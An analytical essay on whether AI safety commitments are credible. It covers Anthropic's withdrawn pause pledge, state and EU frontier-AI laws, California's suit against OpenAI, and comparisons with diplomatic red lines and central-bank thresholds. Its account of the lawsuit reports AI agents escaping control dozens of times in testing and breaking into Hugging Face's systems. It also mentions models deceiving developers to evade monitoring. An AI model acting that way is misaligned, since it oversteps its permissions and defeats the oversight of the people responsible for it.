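Securities law became relevant to Anthropic when it sold shares to the public in November. People who buy newly offered shares can recover losses caused by an important misstatement or omission in the offering documents, usually without proving that the company meant to mislead them. For later statements, investors generally have to show intent or recklessness, and they have to point to something definite. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the chief executive broke the company's code of conduct, because it regarded such a code as aspirational. A developer that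 falsely reported running a test would have a much weaker defense than one that failed to live up to its values.

Shareholders also have little incentive to enforce a pledge to pause, since a pause may cost them money. They would probably sue over a broken pledge only after an accident lowered the share price.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. Under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The state also alleges that OpenAI's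 conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a considerable number of people, and argues that the potential harm outweighs any social value of unsafe testing.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the misleading statements as assurances that OpenAI tested under strict controls and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping before the attack. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

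The case rests partly on OpenAI's published descriptions of its current practice. News reports of the suit mention no allegation that the company failed to act after a model crossed a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, and neither of the state's two claims is brought under California's AI statute. OpenAI could not have avoided the nuisance claim by staying silent, because that claim would not need a published statement, but its public assurances gave the state grounds for a second claim.

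The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. The penalty per defendant would be $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

A court order might matter more than the money. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that a judge could order better monitoring of agents, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement might prevent either. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in, and the FTC has opened an investigation of the whole industry, though such investigations can take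 years.

OpenAI replied that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

### What the new statutes enforce

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish frameworks describing how they approach ten subjects, including how they define and assess capability thresholds, what safeguards they apply as a result, how they use outside assessors and how they manage risks from models they use only internally. The statute does not set the thresholds or specify what a developer must do when a model reaches one.

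The statute requires a developer to follow its own written framework, and only the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the developer's compliance with its framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Employees who work on the most serious risks are protected from retaliation if they report violations to the attorney general, which matters because outsiders would rarely notice a violation.

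The law gives a developer 30 days to publish a change to its framework, so the developer could amend the framework, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. Anthropic's policy is stricter, requiring the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

The law's cutoff of 10^26 training operations also leaves out capable models trained with less computing power, though operations used in later fine-tuning count toward the total. California's technology department must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the cutoff.

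The rules for reporting incidents have a similar gap. Losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring is reportable only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's break-in, which Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, called a mistake. In September Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend wider reporting and independent verification of the frameworks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

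New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The legislature's 2025 version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Rather than supply that detail itself, the legislature mostly adopted California's approach and left it to the companies. The act now requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their own frameworks, in the same words as California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

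The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Enforcement starts in January 2027. Unlike California, New York lets its Department of Financial Services write further rules, which could become important.

Illinois passed its own law in July 2026, with the same maximum fines as New York's. Large developers must follow their published frameworks from 2028 and hire independent auditors every year to check their compliance, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). No other state requires such audits. A ban on misrepresenting compliance with a framework starts in January 2027.

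The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own policies contain. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories write a safety framework, define tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, and state in advance what would make a risk acceptable. They may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable by those criteria. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers.

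| Regime | Who sets the thresholds | What the authorities can penalize | Largest fine | Required outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Breaking its own framework, misleading statements, failure to publish or report | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The developer | Much the same, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
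| Illinois | The developer | Much the same, with frameworks due in 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Yearly independent audit |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | The developer, within the Code's requirements | Breaking the Act, including by failing to reduce systemic risk | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Review by the EU's AI Office |

None of these regimes enforces a fixed capability threshold. The American laws enforce the latest version of whatever the company wrote. The European rules also enforce a general duty that a company cannot remove by editing its framework, but the company still makes the first judgment of what risk is acceptable. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $300 million, which is comparable to the losses from a short delay.

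### Whether enforcement makes policies vaguer

The American statutes give companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks. A developer that promises to test its models every three months and misses one round has broken its framework and may owe up to $1 million. Another that promises to test "periodically" can test once a year, a third as often as the first, and owe nothing. Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late in its policy's first year. The only consequence at the time was a public admission, but under SB 53 the same lapse could be a violation, presumably a minor one.

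The drafter of a company's framework will notice this, but $1 million is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions. A public finding that the company broke its own safety rules is probably the larger risk, since it could harm relations with customers and regulators and give private plaintiffs something to cite. This risk is also greater for a company that made precise promises.

There seems to be no systematic comparison of frameworks before and after these laws, and the record does not fit the theory neatly. Anthropic loosened or blurred several of its rules between October 2024 and May 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also added their clauses about rivals by then. The companies might have been anticipating regulation, since Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, only in September 2024. But they had other reasons to want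 flexibility, which they gave at the time.

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but in the same revision it put a number on its threshold for automated research.

Anthropic's separate compliance document makes the comparison harder still. The company can keep that document modest and put its ambitions in the Responsible Scaling Policy, where missing them may not violate its legal framework. This lets a company publish ambitious goals without risking a fine for each one, but the best-known promises may then be the ones the state is least able to enforce. The separation may not be complete, though. The ban on misleading statements covers any claim a developer makes about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. A state could also argue that the policy itself fits the statute's definition of a framework, which is any documented protocols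 for managing such risks.

Several rules could reduce the incentive to be vague. The European duty to reduce risk applies even to a developer with an empty framework, so leaving out commitments does not protect it. Auditors, like those Illinois will require, may push companies to write rules that can be checked. Under two California laws from September 2026, audits are voluntary, but having one can reduce a developer's legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

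California could also require more detail in the frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats the level of detail as a choice the state still has to make as it implements SB 53. Under this approach, companies design their own practices, because they have much of the expertise, and government bodies verify their claims. AEI argues that required transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and that it holds developers to their safety commitments. Under the American laws, however, developers can amend those commitments, so transparency holds them only to the current version.

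### A promise withdrawn without a breach

No law stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge, and its own policy allowed amendments. The dispute that followed was about whether the company had still broken a promise.

According to thezvi, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's scaling policy tied it to the mast. Habryka had been pressing them about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. They disputed that the company had ever promised this, but said the scaling policy was an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from state-backed hackers.

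Habryka had said for years that the level of security Anthropic pledged was out of reach. He argues that the pledge led people into strategic mistakes. When he warned that China would steal the weights of any powerful American model, some replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible.

Habryka called Anthropic's old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon it. He would have found it strange for Anthropic to pause merely because it had once promised to. But he thinks people should hold a company accountable for breaking a promise even when breaking it is correct. thezvi agrees, and gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change in advance. He objects that Anthropic and its staff gained from the impression that the policy was firm, because critics left them alone and people felt able to work there in good conscience. He argues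 that if its commitment depended on what other developers did, Anthropic should have made that plain from the start.

In 2023, a critic complained that the policy left unclear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently had not read it. After the rewrite, Hubinger explained that he had been defending the text's clarity and had not claimed it would never change. He also said he had always expected such policies to work mainly by turning into regulation. He now considers that extremely unlikely, so he thinks people should expect less from the policies.

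Hubinger is right about the wording of the exchange, but the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and the board's power to rewrite the conditions was an important part of the answer. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. The user would not care that the website had accurately described the old policy.

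Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally. He said that other projects he had worked on had become almost unrecognizable, and that he would never have agreed to a policy that could change only in its details. His earlier writing had presented if-then commitments as a route to regulation and discussed escape clauses. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky was consistent and directed the complaint at other employees. The commenter aysja answered that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure, which many took to be the whole point.

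Karnofsky also doubted how much people had relied on the pledge, since he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom and who had planned around it. Habryka's account of his conversations is fairly specific, but it gives much less detail about how many people changed jobs or dropped objections because of the pledge. The claim that many people based career decisions on the pledge is still mostly assertion.

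Karnofsky also argues that if people treat every safety policy as sacred, companies will avoid writing ambitious ones, since those are the most likely to need changing. Public anger would then create the same incentive as SB 53's fines. This worry is reasonable, but a company can address it by stating which parts of its policy are promises and which are plans. Anthropic has done more of this since February.

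The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. In the earlier example with the pull of 3, an escape clause improved on a fixed rule only when the penalty for using it was large enough to deter casual use but small enough that the developer sometimes used it. Habryka and thezvi want Anthropic to face some penalty for escaping, but they do not want the old rule to have held whatever the consequences. Karnofsky wants the penalty kept small enough that companies still write policies. Neither side has proposed how large the penalty should be, and nobody can set the amount of public anger in advance.

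### What the revision cost Anthropic

The clearest harm to Anthropic was in the press. thezvi found that almost all mainstream coverage said the company had abandoned or walked back its central safety promise, and quoted a Wall Street Journal headline about it dialing back its commitments. He considered this description simplified but not wrong. Calvin was still citing the dropped commitments in October.

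The policy's critics lost trust in the company, but most had not trusted it much before. Anthropic's staff seem to have taken the rewrite calmly. One employee had publicly listed a severe or willful violation of the policy among their red lines. When asked about the rewrite, the employee said that updating a policy and violating it are "completely different actions", and that the new version was a better response to the company's situation. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that AI could "kill all humans", but Jefferson Public Radio connects the resignation with wider fears about the technology and does not mention the policy.

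Nobody has published evidence that customers left over the change, and most people who buy a coding assistant had probably never read the pledge. Investors did not appear to mind either. By August, Anthropic and OpenAI together accounted for about half of the $366 billion in AI venture capital that California had attracted in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Investors might have welcomed the rewrite, since it removed a rule that could have halted the company's main business.

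None of this isolates the effect of the revision, because Anthropic's models were improving rapidly and its revenue was rising with them. But the visible losses look small compared with what Anthropic would have lost by pausing. In the numerical example of a pause pledge, a developer gained 5 from outsiders' trust and lost 3 by breaking its promise, and the arrangement failed because outsiders could predict the breach. Some of Anthropic's supporters did not predict the revision. If the company had their trust for more than two years and then lost it with little harm to itself, it benefited from a promise it could not keep, whether or not anyone there intended this.

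### What other companies' promises are now worth

Anthropic had the strongest reputation for caution among the large developers, so its revision affects how outsiders read everyone else's policies. Suppose an outsider thinks safety pledges in this industry are equally likely to be sturdy (kept under pressure 90 percent of the time) or flimsy (kept 30 percent of the time). The outsider then gives any company a 60 percent chance of keeping its pledge. A dropped pledge is seven times as likely if pledges are flimsy, so after seeing one, the outsider lowers the chance that pledges are sturdy from 50 percent to 12.5 percent, and the chance that the next company keeps its pledge to 37.5 percent.

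Someone who initially put the chance that pledges were sturdy at one in ten would go from 36 percent to 31. Different starting beliefs may explain why the episode shocked some readers and troubled others, such as Williams and Freund, less. The calculation treats the companies as alike, so an outsider who thinks they differ should adjust less.

thezvi drew the lesson in stronger terms, asking why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. He expects the change to make other companies less willing to bear costs for safety and to embolden those who want to race. ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal standards, later wrote that developers "have backslid on safety" over the past year. It is hard to blame Anthropic's example for much of that, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their own ways out a year before.

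A company can also regain some lost credibility through its conduct. In April thezvi promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important sacrifice. The delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic announced in November is a partial test of that. Hubinger once thought there was a substantial chance that the policy's commitments would at some point force a pause, but a betting market on the question had fallen to about zero by spring, and no commitment forced the November delay. The delay therefore supports thezvi's other observation, that he has more hope for a company taking a stand now than for its promise to take one later.

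## Red lines between states

Governments also find it easier to decide on a response when the time comes than to commit to one beforehand. They often announce red lines, limits that others must not cross, but seldom say exactly what would count as crossing one or how they would respond. Article 5 of the NATO treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but requires each of the others to take only "such action as it deems necessary".

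Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, reports that every alliance since 1945 has had flexible language of this kind. He also finds no clear violation of an alliance treaty in that time, but a treaty with a way out is hard to violate. Reiter argues that governments almost never bind themselves to make their threats believable, because a government that can't back out may end up fighting "the wrong war". Many scholars, following Schelling, had thought that governments routinely bound themselves for this purpose.

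### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. A leader can tie hands by making it more painful to back down later, mainly through audience costs. These are the political damage leaders suffer at home when they back down from a public threat. A leader can also sink costs by spending something now, for example on mobilizing troops, that can't be recovered whatever happens next.

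Suppose a rival wants a government's island. The government would lose 6 units by giving up the island and 9 by fighting for it, so it would give it up. If its leader publicly vows to defend the island, and breaking the vow would lose the government another 4, then giving up the island would lose it 10, so it will fight. A rival who understands this may stay away. But if the rival comes anyway, the government loses 9 instead of 6. If the rival was otherwise certain to come, the vow is worth making only when it cuts the chance of a challenge below two-thirds.

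The government could instead spend 7 on sending a fleet. Even if the fleet has no military value, and so does not change what the government would do in a fight, the rival can learn from it. Nobody would spend 7 to save an island worth 6, so the rival can infer that the island is worth much more than that to this government. A government that would lose 14 by giving up the island and 9 by fighting for it would gladly spend 7 to avoid the challenge.

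In Fearon's model, leaders can signal resolve by tying their hands or by sinking costs, and they never bluff with either method. On average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Reiter finds that real leaders usually prefer to sink costs, because they can then strengthen a threat and still stay out of the war.

AI developers have behaved much the same way. Anthropic's 2023 pause pledge was a weak attempt to tie its hands. Its jailbreak filters and its delay in November 2026 were sunk costs. Unlike spending on the fleet, spending on safeguards also makes a later promise easier to keep.

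### Evidence on audience costs

Audience costs are hard to observe because leaders who expect them will avoid empty threats. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) got around this with survey experiments. He gave more than a thousand American adults a story in which one country's army invades another. Some read that the president kept the United States out from the start, and others read that the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion went ahead in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. Disapproval also grew as the president escalated further before backing down.

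An audience cost makes a threat believable only if the adversary knows about it. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested this with 1,404 Americans, who read about a foreign leader threatening a US military base. The share who thought his own people would approve of him was 28.6 points lower when he made the threat and did nothing than when he made no threat. The drop was about as large for a dictator as for an elected leader, which contradicts the common view that democracies make more believable threats.

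These experiments show that people dislike empty threats when a survey draws attention to them, but not that the dislike is strong enough to push a leader into war. Trager objected in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz had not compared audience costs with the political cost of fighting. In the island example, a penalty of 4 for breaking a vow changes the government's decision, but a penalty of 2 does not.

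Historians and political scientists who looked for audience costs in real crises found much less. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched the crises since 1945 and studied those the theory should explain most easily, such as ones with a clear ultimatum. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. They chose the Suez crisis of 1956 because it had the clearest ultimatum, and they classify it as a case where the threatening democracy backed down and its public did not punish the leader.

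Snyder and Borghard's main explanation is that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said earlier. Leaders also leave themselves excuses. They can say that the opponent's action was not quite the kind they had warned about, or that a boycott or a larger defense budget was the promised response. Snyder and Borghard cite another survey experiment, by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in which the penalty shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information.

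The historian Marc Trachtenberg was similarly doubtful after studying about a dozen crises. According to *Audience costs*, a set of course notes, he chose crises among great powers that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. He usually found little sign that the adversary had understood that the democratic leader would find it hard to back down. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev seems to have paid little attention to President Kennedy's problems with voters.

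The political scientist Branislav Slantchev replied that the theory does not address whether democracies generate larger audience costs than other states, so part of Trachtenberg's criticism does not apply to it. Audience costs are also still hard to observe, because leaders may keep their threats vague to avoid the harm of failing to carry out a clear one. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out clear threats, and that anyone can look at what happened to those leaders afterwards.

 
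Companies may follow the same pattern, since Anthropic's staff and investors did little to punish it for dropping its pause pledge.

### Syria

On 20 August 2012, during Syria's civil war, a reporter asked President Barack Obama about the country's chemical weapons. Obama said that a red line for the United States would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his calculus. He didn't say what quantity would cross the line, or what he would do if it were crossed.

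In June 2013 the White House concluded that the Syrian army had used sarin, a nerve agent, on a small scale several times, killing perhaps 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising the rebels more military support. On 21 August rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The US government put the death toll at 1,429, while other counts were several hundred.

Obama prepared to strike. But on 29 August the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against military action, and two days later Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for approval. More Americans opposed a strike than supported one, and Congress looked likely to refuse. On 9 September Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea the same day and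 agreed on a plan with the United States within a week. Syria declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals, and the last of them left the country the following June.

Obama had left both the trigger and the response vague, but almost everybody had understood him to be threatening force, so the vagueness protected him less than he might have expected. In September 2013 he tried another way to distance himself from the threat, saying, "I didn't set a red line. The world set a red line," by which he meant the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

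Critics say Obama destroyed American credibility by not enforcing his red line on Syria's chemical weapons. Some connect this with Russia's seizure of Crimea in early 2014, but the connection is weak. Russia had much more at stake in Ukraine than the United States did, and it had invaded Georgia in 2008, even though George W. Bush had recently shown in Iraq that he was very willing to use force.

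The critics have a better case within Syria itself. In 2014 Assad's forces began dropping chlorine, a common industrial chemical that the disarmament deal could not remove, and the United States did not attack in response. In April 2017 they used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people, so Syria had evidently kept or rebuilt some of its ability to make it. President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days later. A year later, Assad's forces carried out another chemical attack, at Douma, so enforcing the red line did not end the attacks either.

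The deal also removed far more chemical weapons than a strike could have, because bombing stores of nerve agent risks spreading it. If Obama had bound himself in 2012 to respond with missiles, he might have had to turn down the deal. But Russia and Syria offered it only when an attack seemed possible, so the threat still had some credibility.

### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States signed a defense treaty with Taiwan in 1954 but ended the alliance in 1979, when it recognized the government in Beijing. The Taiwan Relations Act of that year requires Washington to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons but leaves open whether American forces would fight, a policy called strategic ambiguity.

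The policy aims to deter Beijing from attacking without encouraging Taiwan's government in Taipei to provoke it. Suppose that Beijing would gain 10 by taking the island if the United States stayed out, and lose 30 if the United States fought. Beijing would then attack only if it put the chance of American intervention below 25 percent. Suppose also that Taipei would gain 5 by declaring independence with American protection and lose 20 without it. Taipei would then declare independence only if it put that chance above 80 percent. If both think the chance is between 25 and 80 percent, neither acts. A fully credible promise to fight would restrain only Beijing, and a fully credible promise to stay out would restrain only Taipei.

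The case for clarity is that this range has narrowed. UDN's *川普正終結戰略模糊？*, a Chinese-language summary of a *Foreign Policy* column by James Crabtree, notes that the policy dates from when the United States was far stronger than China. If China's military growth reduced its loss in a war with the United States from 30 to 5, Beijing would attack at any chance of American intervention below 67 percent, leaving a range of only 67 to 80 percent. At a loss of 2, no level of doubt would restrain both sides. Richard Haass, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, called for an explicit commitment in 2020, and President Biden said several times that the United States would defend Taiwan.

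Washington could promise to defend Taiwan unless Taipei had provoked the attack, which in principle would restrain both Beijing and Taipei. But somebody would have to decide what counted as provocation, probably in the first hours of a war. Ambiguity has a similar weakness, because it works only if Beijing and Taipei roughly agree on how likely Washington is to intervene. If Beijing thinks the chance is 10 percent and Taipei thinks it is 90, ambiguity is worse than a clear promise either way.

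President Trump has kept to the formula but may have changed what people infer from it. IBTimes UK's *Trump Refuses to Commit to Defending Taiwan After Xi Raises It Directly* reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, asked him in May 2026 whether the United States would defend Taiwan, and Trump answered, "I don't talk about that." Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the policy had not changed. But DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* recounts that Trump had also delayed an arms package of about $14 billion, which he called a "very good negotiating chip". Crabtree worries that the ambiguity is giving way to a quiet conclusion in Beijing that the United States will stay out. Jennifer Kavanagh, of the think tank Defense Priorities, thinks Washington should openly adopt a policy of staying out.

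Lissner and Rapp-Hooper, in *A Recipe for Disaster in Taiwan*, warn that China is developing ways to put pressure on Taiwan without starting a war. Even a firm promise to respond to an invasion would not cover these. China has not invaded under the present American policy of ambiguity, but that is weak evidence that the policy works, since American military strength and China's dependence on trade may have been enough to prevent an invasion.

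### Threats to others and promises about oneself

Governments give similar reasons across disputes for keeping their red lines vague. A clear line shows an opponent how far it can go, as Assad found with chlorine. The threatened response may be wrong when the time comes, as missiles might have been in 2013. An ally may take more risks if it has a firm promise of support, and a rival may challenge that promise when keeping it would be hardest.

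These reasons for vagueness apply to threats, which are meant to change what other people do. But a capability policy is mostly a promise about the developer's own conduct. A 50% chance of war with the United States may be enough to deter China, whereas a 50% chance that a developer will pause gives the public only about half the protection of a certain pause, and people who have to plan for the worst must assume the developer won't pause.

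The argument that a precise line invites others to go right up to it also applies differently to AI developers. Washington has a reason not to reveal exactly where an American red line is, because Beijing decides how closely to approach it. But a developer approaches its own capability threshold by training its own models, and it usually measures their capabilities too. A precise threshold may tempt the developer to stay just below it, but a vague one gives it even more room.

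A wrong response is also worse for states than for AI developers. Reiter attributes states' reluctance to bind themselves to the enormous harm of fighting the wrong war, especially between nuclear powers, and he expects people to bind themselves more readily where mistakes are less terrible. A developer that pauses unnecessarily can start again, so its mistake is less terrible unless a reckless rival causes a catastrophe in the meantime. The worry about exploitation does apply to developers, since a competitor that knows exactly when a developer must stop can plan its own push for that moment.

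PoliSciData's *Threats vs Promises* summarizes a survey experiment in which presidents lost significant support for entering a conflict after promising to stay out, as well as for backing away from a threat. A promise of restraint can therefore constrain whoever makes it, but only if the audience can notice a breach and wants to punish it.

### The US and Chinese statements on AI

Governments are most like developers when they promise each other restraint. The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control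 of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

The Chinese account was different. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), which relays the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. His statement covers all AI, does not mention the military, and describes what the countries should do, not what they had agreed. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gives no details of them.

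Bessent described the agreement as covering "any military decisions", then "major military actions", and then said that nobody should launch a major operation without human involvement. A general who ordered an attack but left software to choose each target would break the broadest version and comply with the narrowest.

The governments were able to put other promises in writing. At the same summit, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). In November 2024 Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.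 That promise covered one decision that neither government was likely to want to leave to AI. The 2026 agreement, on its broadest reading, would restrict uses of AI that both armed forces are working on. In September the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

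Neither government has explained why it left the agreement out. Without a text, an official who ignores it faces few consequences, because nobody can point to the words he broke. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, but also that the United States "must stay ahead". Liao supports the principle, but warns that unless it is clear which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on what the machine recommends. A human would still be involved in that case. He adds that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. The two governments would probably need some before they could write down which decisions to reserve for people.

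## Numerical triggers in interest rates, budgets and bank supervision

When Obama drew his red line in Syria, he did not specify a quantity of chemical weapons or a response. Governments have sometimes tied actions to published numbers instead. Two central banks did this with unemployment, the US Congress did it with the budget deficit, and American bank supervisors still do it with bank capital.

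### The Federal Reserve and 6.5 percent

By the end of 2012 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had held its main interest rate near zero for four years and could hardly cut it further. It could still help the economy by persuading people that the rate would stay low for a long time. Such a plan is time-inconsistent, because a central bank may want to raise rates once the economy has recovered, despite what it said earlier.

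The Federal Reserve had first named a date for the earliest rise in interest rates, then postponed it twice. On 12 December 2012 it replaced the date with conditions (Federal Reserve, 2012). It expected to keep its main rate between 0 and 0.25 percent at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 percent, it projected inflation of no more than 2.5 percent one to two years ahead, and the public's longer-term expectations of inflation stayed steady. It said it would also consider other information. Unemployment had been 7.7 percent in November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains*, Chairman Ben Bernanke said that the old date and the new threshold both pointed to a rise in 2015.

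Unemployment then fell faster, and inflation stayed lower, than the Fed expected. In December 2013 the Fed said it would probably hold the rate near zero until "well past the time" unemployment dropped below 6.5 percent. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7 percent, the Federal Reserve (2014) removed the 6.5 percent threshold and said it would instead look at "a wide range of information" about jobs, inflation and financial markets.

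The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014) records a reporter asking the new chair, Janet Yellen, whether the Fed had considered lowering its unemployment threshold to 6 percent. Yellen replied that 6.5 percent had been easy to choose because, with unemployment above that level, the economy was so far from full employment that the Fed "wouldn't dream of" raising rates. Nearer the goal, she said, the Fed needed many indicators to judge how far it still had to go. A rough threshold is good enough to rule out action when the danger is distant, but it doesn't help much with the close decision later.

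One member, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the change because he thought it weakened the Fed's credibility on returning inflation to 2 percent. But the Fed kept its promise, which was only that it would not raise rates too early. It first raised them in December 2015.

### The Bank of England and 7 percent

In August 2013 the Bank of England promised not to raise its interest rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment fell to 7 percent. The Bank's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) explains that unemployment is a fairly steady measure of unused capacity, that statisticians seldom revise it much, and that most people understand it. The Bank called 7 percent a threshold rather than a trigger because reaching it would only lead the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the rate, to reconsider.

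The promise would lapse early if any of three "knockouts" occurred:

- The committee thought it more likely than not that inflation would be 2.5 percent or higher in 18 to 24 months.
- The public's medium-term expectations of inflation were no longer firmly tied to the 2 percent target.
- The Financial Policy Committee, a separate body at the Bank, judged that low rates seriously threatened the financial system and that regulators could not contain the threat by other means.

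The first knockout sounds precise, but it depended on the committee's own forecast. Only the third gave the decision to somebody else.

None of them was triggered, because unemployment reached 7 percent first. The Bank of England's August *Inflation Report* (2013) gave about an even chance that unemployment would reach 7 percent by the third quarter of 2016, the end of its forecast period. A later forecast, reported in City A.M.'s *Bank of England plays down faster fall in unemployment says Capital Economics*, gave a two-in-five chance of reaching it by the end of 2014. In January 2014, according to the Bank of England (2014), outside forecasters still expected it in February 2015. Unemployment was below 7 percent by February 2014, about two and a half years before the end of the August forecast period.

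Unemployment reached the threshold sooner than the Bank had expected, mainly because productivity did not recover along with demand. The Bank had forecast that it would, though it had warned that this was very uncertain. When output grows by 2 percent and productivity does not grow, firms need 2 percent more labor, and almost half a million more people found work in about six months. The Bank's staff also lowered their estimate of the unemployment rate that the economy could sustain, to between 6 and 6.5 percent, so there was still slack in the economy when unemployment reached the threshold.

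The Bank of England's February 2014 *Inflation Report* replaced the threshold while unemployment was still 7.1 percent. The Bank now aimed to use up the economy's spare capacity, which it put at 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP, over two to three years, and then to raise rates only gradually. This was closer to what the Bank cared about but harder for outsiders to check, because spare capacity is the Bank's own estimate, while anybody could look up the unemployment rate.

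### Gramm-Rudman-Hollings

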